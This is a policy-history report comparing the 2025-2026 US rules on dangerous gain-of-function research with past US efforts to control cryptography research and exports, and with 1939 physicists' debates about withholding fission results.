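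Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months. In the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), agencies had to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States. The order defined this research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, if the results could have significant consequences for society.

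NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research on 7 May 2025 and then searched its existing grants for such work. It publicly criticised how its own staff handled the search. According to the NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled the staff and ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

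The longer list included some surprising projects. Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so few scientists regard it as a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*.

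### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bears the date 20 July and came out eight days later. It abandons lists of named pathogens and asks what an experiment might do. The policy covers seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
2. weakening the body's immune response to it or the protection that a vaccine gives
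3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The policy covers research with an outcome on this list only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Without this second condition, the policy would cover a great deal of ordinary microbiology. For example, breeding drug-resistant bacteria to study how resistance arises would meet the third outcome, even if the bacteria could hardly harm anyone outside the laboratory. But the second condition is still broad. The policy's examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm product, and the harm can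 also come from dangerous information.

Under the policy, the government will not fund a project that seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or runs a "substantial risk" of it. A project that "could potentially" lead to one counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and the government may fund it after a review. Research "has the potential" to produce a result if scientists in the field would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

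These phrases have no probabilities attached. Suppose an experiment has a 3 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible. One committee might call this highly unlikely and approve the work without further review. Another might call it non-trivial and send it to Washington. A third, considering how large a pandemic could be, might judge the risk substantial and the experiment prohibited.

The policy halts federal funding for prohibited work. Stronger containment does not make that work eligible, although it would have under the recombinant DNA guidelines. The policy is meant to redirect potential dangerous research by requiring researchers to write a plan that changes the experiment so that it will not produce a dangerous result. However, one passage confuses this by defining the plan as "not a plan on how to allow" either dangerous or potential dangerous research, although elsewhere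 the policy allows the latter after review.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, the researcher and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A new independent body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. In a declared emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, agency heads can ask for a review within 30 days.

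NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has presented the new body as the end of a system in which agencies judged their own work. The body is a real change from the 2017 system. The old panel reviewed only what an agency chose to refer and kept its membership secret, partly because staff had received threats. The new body will publish its members' names, include experts in law enforcement and security as well as biology, and report each year on its recommendations. But the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision after hearing its advice.

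Each year the body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their projects are harmless. Even at that maximum rate, a false attestation would have a 75 per cent chance of not being audited. If a researcher filed one every year for four years, there would be about a 32 per cent chance that none would be audited. When a false attestation was audited, the auditor would still have to recognise the problem in the file.

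The penalties are heavy enough to matter despite those odds. An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and become ineligible for new life sciences funding for up to five years, and an employee's violation can count as the institution's. Grant recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, a term from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

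Researchers can also be penalised for failing to notice a dangerous result they did not intend. If an experiment unexpectedly produces one, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failure to "recognize and report" it can bring the same five-year exclusion as a deliberate lie. This gives laboratories a strong reason to watch for surprises, but also a reason to avoid experiments where surprises are likely.

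### What has taken effect

The policy gave agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. It gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to adapt their own review procedures, funding mechanisms and grant terms. Institutions must also have their review committees in place by the January date. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only the 120-day deadline, which is the one that applies to laboratories waiting for instructions.

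Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes, with entries up to 16 November, included no such guidance from NIH. NIH had issued only its July notice, which summarises the policy, and a statement by its director. The independent body was due by mid-October. NIH will not start processing the paused projects until both the guidance and the body exist. In September, 40 projects from 2025 were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, and NIH had added at least a few more. So far, the new regime has affected research mostly through this suspension, which was supposed to be temporary.

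### Private money and computer models

The prohibition applies to federal funding. A footnote to the policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require new legislation, and it leaves private research to a working group.

The funding rules cover some private research. A university that receives any federal life sciences money must examine all its research in the field, including privately funded projects, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder each year. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop that work but does not require it to. A company or institute with no federal funding does not have to report. The government warns that ignoring the policy could hurt its chances of getting federal grants or contracts later, but this does not affect a company that never applies for them.

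Nobody seems to know how much this gap matters. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. But most pathogen research does not make pathogens more dangerous, and the private share of the research that does could be much smaller or larger. White House officials could not provide a figure when GAO asked for one. One federal programme regulates private laboratories by law, but only if they handle agents on an official list. The virus that causes COVID-19 was not on the list during the pandemic, because listing it would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with reports and inspections.

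The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would have a board vote on whether an agency may fund a high-risk project. The vote would bind the agency, unlike the advice of the new independent body. But the board would review only federal funding, so the bill would not cover privately funded research either. A committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

The policy also excludes purely computational research, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Scientists may build models and use them to design new forms of biological agents, but the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

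One good reason to exempt computer modelling is that a model cannot infect a laboratory worker. Some critics of gain-of-function experiments have proposed modelling as a safer way to study how viruses evolve, so the exemption may encourage researchers to switch. But it protects people only from accidents. A design that somebody could misuse is just as dangerous if it comes from a computer, and a privately funded laboratory could make the agent without any federal review. The policy counts dangerous information among the harms that can make an experiment unacceptable, so exempting research that produces only information looks inconsistent.

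### Have the rules changed the research?

Funding rules have changed what the US government pays for. In 2014 and again in 2025, NIH stopped funding projects on a list it had drawn up, and in at least one case it persuaded researchers to use a safer method. GAO also found that the terms of the two bird flu grants NIH approved after review matched the review panel's recommendations.

Project counts are a poor measure of how much dangerous research the rules have prevented. NIH identified 21 projects in 2014, referred four in the following years, and suspended more than 40 in the summer of 2025. The number rose in 2025 because of a wider definition and an order to stop anything that might fit it. The counts therefore don't show that the 2025 order reduced the danger ten times as much as the 2017 framework did, especially since half the suspended projects were on tuberculosis.

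The evidence is weaker still on whether funding rules have driven researchers out of the field or moved their work elsewhere. The American Society for Microbiology warned in its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* that the 2025 suspensions could drive researchers out of the field and weaken US leadership. The Congressional Research Service has said that restrictions could push work into countries with looser rules or into private laboratories. Both are plausible predictions rather than measurements. One way to test them would be to compare the scientists whose projects NIH paused in 2014 with similar scientists who kept their grants, and see who changed subject, published less or moved abroad. GAO's audits examine procedures and count projects, but do not track what happened to individual scientists.

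When NIH pays for an experiment abroad, it can require safety measures and progress reports. If it withdraws the money and another government takes over the funding, the experiment continues without NIH's conditions. The new policy keeps American taxpayers from funding such work, but it could leave the United States knowing less about it.

There is also no good measure of the danger itself. No source in the literature GAO reviewed identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from this kind of research. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed could not name one either, though one of the seven thought a laboratory origin for COVID-19 was possible. The eighth believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic. Laboratories report accidents to different agencies under different rules, or only to their own institutions, so there is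 no complete record that would show a fall in accidents.

### Too broad or too narrow?

Many virologists think the latest rules will stop useful work. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they run it. She believes the policy is intended to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. The society also argues that the suspended projects had already been through careful review.

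Supporters of the policy can say that it does not prohibit the development of essential vaccines and drugs, and that it requires reviewers to weigh these benefits against the risks. Proposals are also judged by what experts would expect, so a scientist does not need to foresee every result. But researchers also face penalties for failing to recognise results that nobody expected, which weakens this defence. The tuberculosis suspensions are harder to defend. NIH described the pause as temporary, pending a proper decision on each project, but the scientists were still waiting more than a year later.

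Biosafety critics have the opposite complaint, that the earlier rules were too weak. Under the 2017 framework, the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether to refer it for review outside the agency, and it referred four projects in about eight years. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported complaints that the reviews were largely secret and ignored work without US government funding. Other rules could also be narrow. In 2022, Boston University researchers announced that they had combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The federal list of dangerous agents covered hybrids of that virus with the original SARS virus, but not hybrids of two COVID-19 strains.

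Defenders of the earlier rules reply that reviews were rare because the experiments were rare. They also argue that the work is worth its risks, because only a gain-of-function experiment can prove that a wild virus could acquire pandemic traits. Critics doubt that this proof is very useful, because a laboratory may find a dangerous mutation that never occurs in nature, while vaccine makers respond to strains that occur in nature. Seven of GAO's eight experts agreed that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments.

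The two sides agree more than they seem to about vague wording. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Lipsitch, who cautiously supported the 2025 order, said agencies could apply the 2026 policy too loosely or too strictly. He and Gronvall both worry that uncertainty will hold back research with almost no risk.

Whether people apply a vague rule too loosely or too strictly probably depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Under the 2017 framework, an agency that failed to refer a borderline project faced no penalty, so the safest course for everyone involved in the grant was to call it ordinary research. In 2025, NIH staff tried to exercise the same kind of judgement, and their superiors publicly overruled them. Under the 2026 policy, the safest course is to give up a borderline project, because a university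 that misjudges one could lose its life sciences funding for five years, while a university that abandons a harmless project loses only that project.

Worked examples would help more than another definition because they would show both a nervous university and a reluctant agency which research the rules cover. The 2017 framework referred users to examples, but GAO found that these mostly repeated the definition. In 2023 GAO asked the health department to specify what "reasonably anticipated" meant, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

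## Why could the United States not control cryptography research, and what did it control instead?

Cryptographers, who study codes and ciphers, need little more than mathematics and a computer, so funding rules have less influence on them than on virologists, who need grants and expensive laboratories. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, tried to control what academic cryptographers published. No law clearly allowed this, and the agency could not get a new one. But the government could license exports and set technical standards, and for more than twenty years it used both to influence which ciphers people could buy.

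### Why the NSA was worried

In an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver share a secret key, which they must exchange safely before they can write to each other. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which removes the need for that exchange. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) explains that each person has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unscramble it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA, which relies on multiplication being easier than factoring. Multiplying 61 by 53 is quick, but finding those two factors from their product, 3,233, takes longer. If each factor had a hundred digits, no computer of the 1970s could have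 found them.

Wallerstein (1982) writes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the government feared published research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the NSA could not break, or to notice weaknesses in the ones they already used. It might also help them attack American codes, some of which ran on equipment from soon after the Second World War.

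The danger of cryptography research was more disputed than that of a deadly virus, because the research also protected the public. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Hellman argued that businesses and individuals were coming to depend on computers, and that poor commercial ciphers were themselves a threat to national security. Opinion was also divided inside the NSA, whose declassified history records an argument that, in the long run, securing one's own communications mattered more than reading the enemy's.

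### Attempts to control the research

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with papers by Hellman and his students. He warned that publishing work on cryptography could break the arms export rules, which covered ciphers as well as weapons. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee found that he had written on his own initiative. According to the NSA's history, he had already been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with other ideas.

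Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that he could legally publish, but warned that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman presented the papers himself to protect his students, who stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action. The ideas were already spreading. *Scientific American* had described RSA that August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

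Patent law gave the government clearer powers. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Wallerstein reports that both cases caused an uproar and that the government lifted the orders within months. Secrecy orders had limited reach anyway, because they applied to patent applications and an academic could publish without filing one.

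In 1977, NSA officials also asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded some of Hellman's and Rivest's work, for a say in future grants. The NSF agreed to send them proposals for comment, but it would not accept an objection without reasons, and it kept the final decision. Seeing the proposals was of limited use. The NSA had already reviewed and approved the Rivest grant that led to RSA, because the wording was too general to reveal the threat, according to an internal history cited by Stanford Magazine. A reviewer of pathogen research can at least ask which organism the scientists will alter, but in mathematics the dangerous idea may not exist yet when the researcher applies for money.

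In 1980 the NSA told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security. It offered to fund the work itself, but Adleman feared that his research would end up classified. The NSF gave him a grant on the condition that he show it any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for Rivest. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that sole control of funding would have let the NSA review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should keep funding cryptography, so the NSA never gained that control.

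Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became the NSA's director the same month Meyer wrote his letter, first hoped for a new law. The agency's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for violators. The NSA's history calls the draft "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer Pentagon controls on trade.

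The existing arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), did little to help the government control cryptography research. A 1978 Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concludes that requiring a licence for cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before somebody speaks or publishes. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same office found in 1981 that a revised version of the rules was presumptively unconstitutional when applied to people who had no link to a foreign business and merely had reason to believe that foreigners might use their information to make arms. Cryptography also had no equivalent of the law that made some information in nuclear physics secret from the moment it was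 created.

### Voluntary review

Inman then tried persuasion. He visited Berkeley, where he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour. The vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, then asked his colleagues how they would deal with the danger if Inman was telling the truth about it. Inman recalled that the mood changed at once and people began discussing compromises.

In 1980 the American Council on Education formed a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers but rejected it, partly because the members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

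Under the plan they recommended, the NSA invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice. Davida was the only member to dissent, partly because he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. Hellman voted in favour, and later became one of the first to apply for the NSA's new research grants.

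Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that the NSA had reviewed by 1982. The agency thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019) gives a total of 25 but cites a March 1982 hearing, so this may be an earlier count. According to the NSA's history, reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. In one case the agency helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

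Accounts differ on how long the system lasted. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect and saw no lasting harm to academic research. Inman remembered it falling apart after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be right if the procedure still existed after most authors had stopped using it.

Researchers accepted the review because it required so little of them, and for the same reason it probably did little to reduce the NSA's main fear, that a "blockbuster" paper would be published. Voluntary review is a weak defence against this, since a researcher who makes a major discovery has the strongest reasons to publish quickly. The paper that had most alarmed the NSA came out four years before the system began. Wallerstein also points out that conditions were unusually favourable. The field had a few dozen researchers who published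 fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the subject.

### A standard with a shorter key

The NSA had more influence over products. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. The most promising design came from IBM, so the NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work, a security clearance and worked on the design with him. According to the NSA's history, one reason the agency helped was that a single influential standard might drive out competitors, leaving it with fewer ciphers to worry about.

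The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, with a 56-bit key. According to Stanford Magazine, the NSA had wanted to cut IBM's key from 64 bits to 48, and 56 was the compromise. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes 256 times as much work as a 48-bit key, and a 64-bit key takes 256 times as much again. The National Research Council gives the original length as 128 bits, apparently counting from an earlier version of IBM's cipher.

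In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it. The declassified record shows that this denial was misleading at best. But some of the agency's other changes seem to have made DES stronger against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few outsiders knew about then.

Critics estimated that a machine able to break DES would cost about $9 million, which a government could afford and an ordinary thief could not. Inman has since said that the NSA wanted a cipher strong enough to protect people and companies from everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

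The standard was very successful at steering the market. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES, and by the early 1990s DES was the most widely used cipher in the world. The government required it only for its own data, but other buyers also wanted something tested and compatible. This popularity became an obstacle for the NSA when it proposed a replacement in 1987, because the banks had already spent so much on DES that they asked to keep it.

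### Export licences and 40-bit keys

The government treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each export, which suited commerce badly. Diffie and Landau (2005) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that approval took weeks or months, often longer than a customer would wait even for a major system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, although many manufacturers sold through dealers and did not know who that was. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere.

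In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products using either of two permitted ciphers could get quick approval if the key was no longer than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The table shows how long the same computer would have taken to try every key at other lengths.

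| Key length | Where it applied | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | The 1992 export deal | 1 month |
| 56 bits | DES | 65,536 months, or about 5,500 years |
| 64 bits | The limit for uncontrolled mass-market products in a 1998 international agreement | About 1.4 million years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | About 92 billion years |
| 128 bits | What many customers wanted by 1998 | About 26 trillion trillion years |

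DES is less secure than the 5,500-year figure implies, because attackers can divide the work. They could finish in a month with 65,536 such computers, and special-purpose machines would need far fewer processors.

Diffie and Landau doubt that either side liked the 40-bit limit. A month's protection is too short for business plans or personnel records. But even weak encryption hinders an intelligence agency, whose equipment has to identify each message worth recording within a fraction of a second. If a few per cent of the world's messages had used 40-bit keys, the NSA could no longer have sorted them that quickly.

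### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a phone that encrypted calls with DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which offered a stronger 80-bit cipher but let the government listen in. Under this system, which officials called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could combine the halves. Nearly all the written comments on the proposal opposed it. The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994 as a voluntary standard, but hardly anyone outside government wanted it.

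That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The weak point was a 16-bit checksum, which a user could forge after about 65,000 tries. Kehl and colleagues, who campaign for strong encryption, call his discovery the "final death blow".

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that the flaw was decisive, because the government kept pursuing key escrow until 1997. In later versions of key escrow, private companies would hold the keys. In 1996 the White House offered to let companies export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop a key recovery system. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and campaign groups. Most thought the policy failed because technology companies, led by Microsoft, argued that foreign customers would refuse to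 buy products the US government could unlock. Stewart Baker, once the NSA's general counsel, said that nobody had examined this claim very closely, and that nobody relied on the NSA for market studies.

The two explanations can be reconciled because Blaze's discovery undermined one chip, while the companies' objection applied to any system that gave the US government access. That objection became harder to answer in 1997, when the European Commission rejected key escrow and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to support it.

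### The January 2000 rules

The Commerce Department, which would use its export powers on AI models in 2026, took over most encryption licensing from the State Department in 1996. State Department officials moved with the work, and at first little changed. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit DES key in under three days. Two months later the government relaxed controls on 56-bit products without demanding access to the keys, a change Diffie and Landau call "too little, too late".

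By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration gave in before the full House could vote, which let it keep control of the details. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor. Companies could export widely sold products after a single review that was supposed to take no more than 30 days. People who published open-source software only had to notify the government.

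The government still kept the controls that mattered most for intercepting communications. Many sales to foreign governments continued to need approval, and the looser rules excluded products designed to protect large communications networks, which are the main target of American communications intelligence.

Diffie and Landau think the internet did the most to force the change, because it created a demand for encryption and made software hard to keep inside a country. Open-source software made control even harder, because programmers around the world could add encryption that an American version lacked. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and the export rules discouraged companies from making it secure enough.

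### Is code speech?

After the Justice Department's opinions on publishing ideas, the government based its case for export licences on a distinction between describing a cipher and supplying one. Source code was hard to classify because it is the text of a program, which people can read and a computer can turn into a working product. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a disk of source code from a published book on cryptography. The book was already on sale overseas, but the State Department ruled that the disk needed a licence because it could be used to encrypt messages, regardless of the information it contained. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in 1996.

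Daniel Bernstein had more success in California. As a graduate student he had written a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. For example, an application could go to the president, who had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review the final decision.

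Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. The ruling protected encryption source code as cryptographers use it to communicate. In dissent, Judge T. G. Nelson argued that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine and that most people who receive it are not interested in the ideas it contains.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed its rules and persuaded the court that the case was moot. A withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, although people often cite Bernstein as having established that code is speech.

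Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in April 2000 on a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But he added that national security can outweigh this protection, and that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. The court did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider the new version of the rules.

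Neither case therefore left a standing appeals court ruling that the government could not license encryption exports. Former officials disagree about how much the cases influenced policy. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the White House's work on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that policy papers never treated the lawsuits as important. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, thought the rulings were the main reason the government abandoned key escrow.

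### Did export control work?

Diffie and Landau argue that export control was "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of cryptography, both in the United States and abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales in other countries. It could have sold a stronger version at home, but making two versions cost more, the two had to work together, and foreign customers would be reminded that theirs was worse. Many companies therefore sold the weaker version everywhere, so the government influenced domestic encryption without outlawing its use. Diffie and Landau were not neutral, since Diffie had helped invent public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company. But Jarvis and Martin describe the same effect.

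Foley considers the regulations a failure because the ideas were public and foreign companies could build their own products. In 1993 an American software industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES. There is clear evidence that the controls shifted business to foreign companies. A federal advisory committee reported in 1998 that American companies were arranging for foreign partners to add encryption to their software, and that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had benefited from the controls.

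But these figures count products, and the NSA cared about how many people used them. Pretty Good Privacy, a free email encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, spread around the world in the early 1990s despite a criminal investigation into its export, but few people could work out how to use it. Baker recalled that the NSA would gladly have let small developers write whatever they liked if no company earning more than $10 million a year tried to write an encryption program. The agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. It had more to fear from encryption built into software that millions of people already used, and the large American companies that made that software obeyed the export rules.

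Diffie and Landau's view seems more accurate for the early and middle 1990s. Export control did not keep strong ciphers from determined people, but it probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because demand was already weak. Inman said that the NSA's worst fears had not come true, mainly because few people outside government wanted encryption even after good systems became available. Diffie and Landau also acknowledge that encryption was expensive to introduce and brought little benefit until nearly everyone had it.

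However, limiting encryption could also be dangerous. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could provide ciphers to protect companies' secrets as well as the government's. He mentioned the theft of F-35 fighter jet design data as an example of the harm weak commercial security can do.

### What weak ciphers cost later

The export rules also left a weakness in the internet. To comply with them, programmers in the 1990s added deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers to web browsers and servers for use with foreign customers. These ciphers were unnecessary after 2000, but many programs still contained them.

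In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited software's remaining support for the weak encryption once meant for export. An attacker who could intercept a connection could trick a modern browser and server into using a 512-bit public key. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection. In FREAK, the attacker could then break the server's key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. The NSA's own website was among those vulnerable. Logjam affected about 8 per cent of the million most popular websites that offered secure connections.

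Software companies soon repaired the flaws, and there is no good evidence of how often criminals or spies had used them. But the flaws had left both Americans and foreigners exposed fifteen years after the policy ended. A government can easily repeal an export limit but cannot recall the software that companies wrote to comply with it.

### Standards by open competition

The government had more lasting success when it asked researchers to help choose a standard. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, invited anyone in the world to propose a successor to DES. It specified what the cipher had to do, including support for keys of at least 128 bits, and required the designers to publish their methods. For DES, IBM had withheld some of its design reasoning at the NSA's request, which fed suspicions of a hidden weakness.

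NIST accepted fifteen entries, and cryptographers spent the next two years trying to break one another's designs. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard. The NSA later approved the cipher for protecting top-secret information.

NIST has since used open contests for other standards, including public-key methods meant to resist quantum computers. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on a single processor core. The contest exposed the flaw before SIKE could become a standard.

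A random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG became a standard in the 2000s without such a contest. Encryption keys are made from unpredictable numbers, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can often read the messages. Researchers pointed out a possible back door in it in 2007. In 2013, as Jarvis and Martin recount, *The New York Times* reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had put it there. By then the company RSA had made the generator the default in one of its main products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

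Open competitions steer research by offering a clear goal and worldwide use for the winning design. They gave cryptographers a reason to spend years on the problems NIST chose, and nobody needed a licence or had to delay a paper. But NIST was asking researchers to make public ciphers stronger, which they already wanted to do. A contest would have been little use to the NSA in 1977, when it wanted researchers to publish less.

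## Does withholding results slow a dangerous line of research?

The NSA began its voluntary review of cryptography papers four years after the paper that worried it most was published. Physicists working on uranium had a chance to act before the key result was published. In early 1939, some of them realised that a few laboratories were close to a result with military uses, and they tried to persuade everyone involved to keep it from Nazi Germany.

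The result concerned chain reactions. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split, or fission, and release energy. If it also releases new neutrons, they can split other nuclei. The average number of fissions that each fission causes is called k. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it continues steadily, and at 2 a single fission would lead to about a thousand in the tenth generation. At the start of 1939, nobody had shown that fission released any neutrons.

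### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions for years. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935, before the discovery of fission, he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

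When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard made the same case to Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He said that American physicists might decide to withhold their results and promised to send a cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

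The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publication. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would help show whether a chain reaction was possible.

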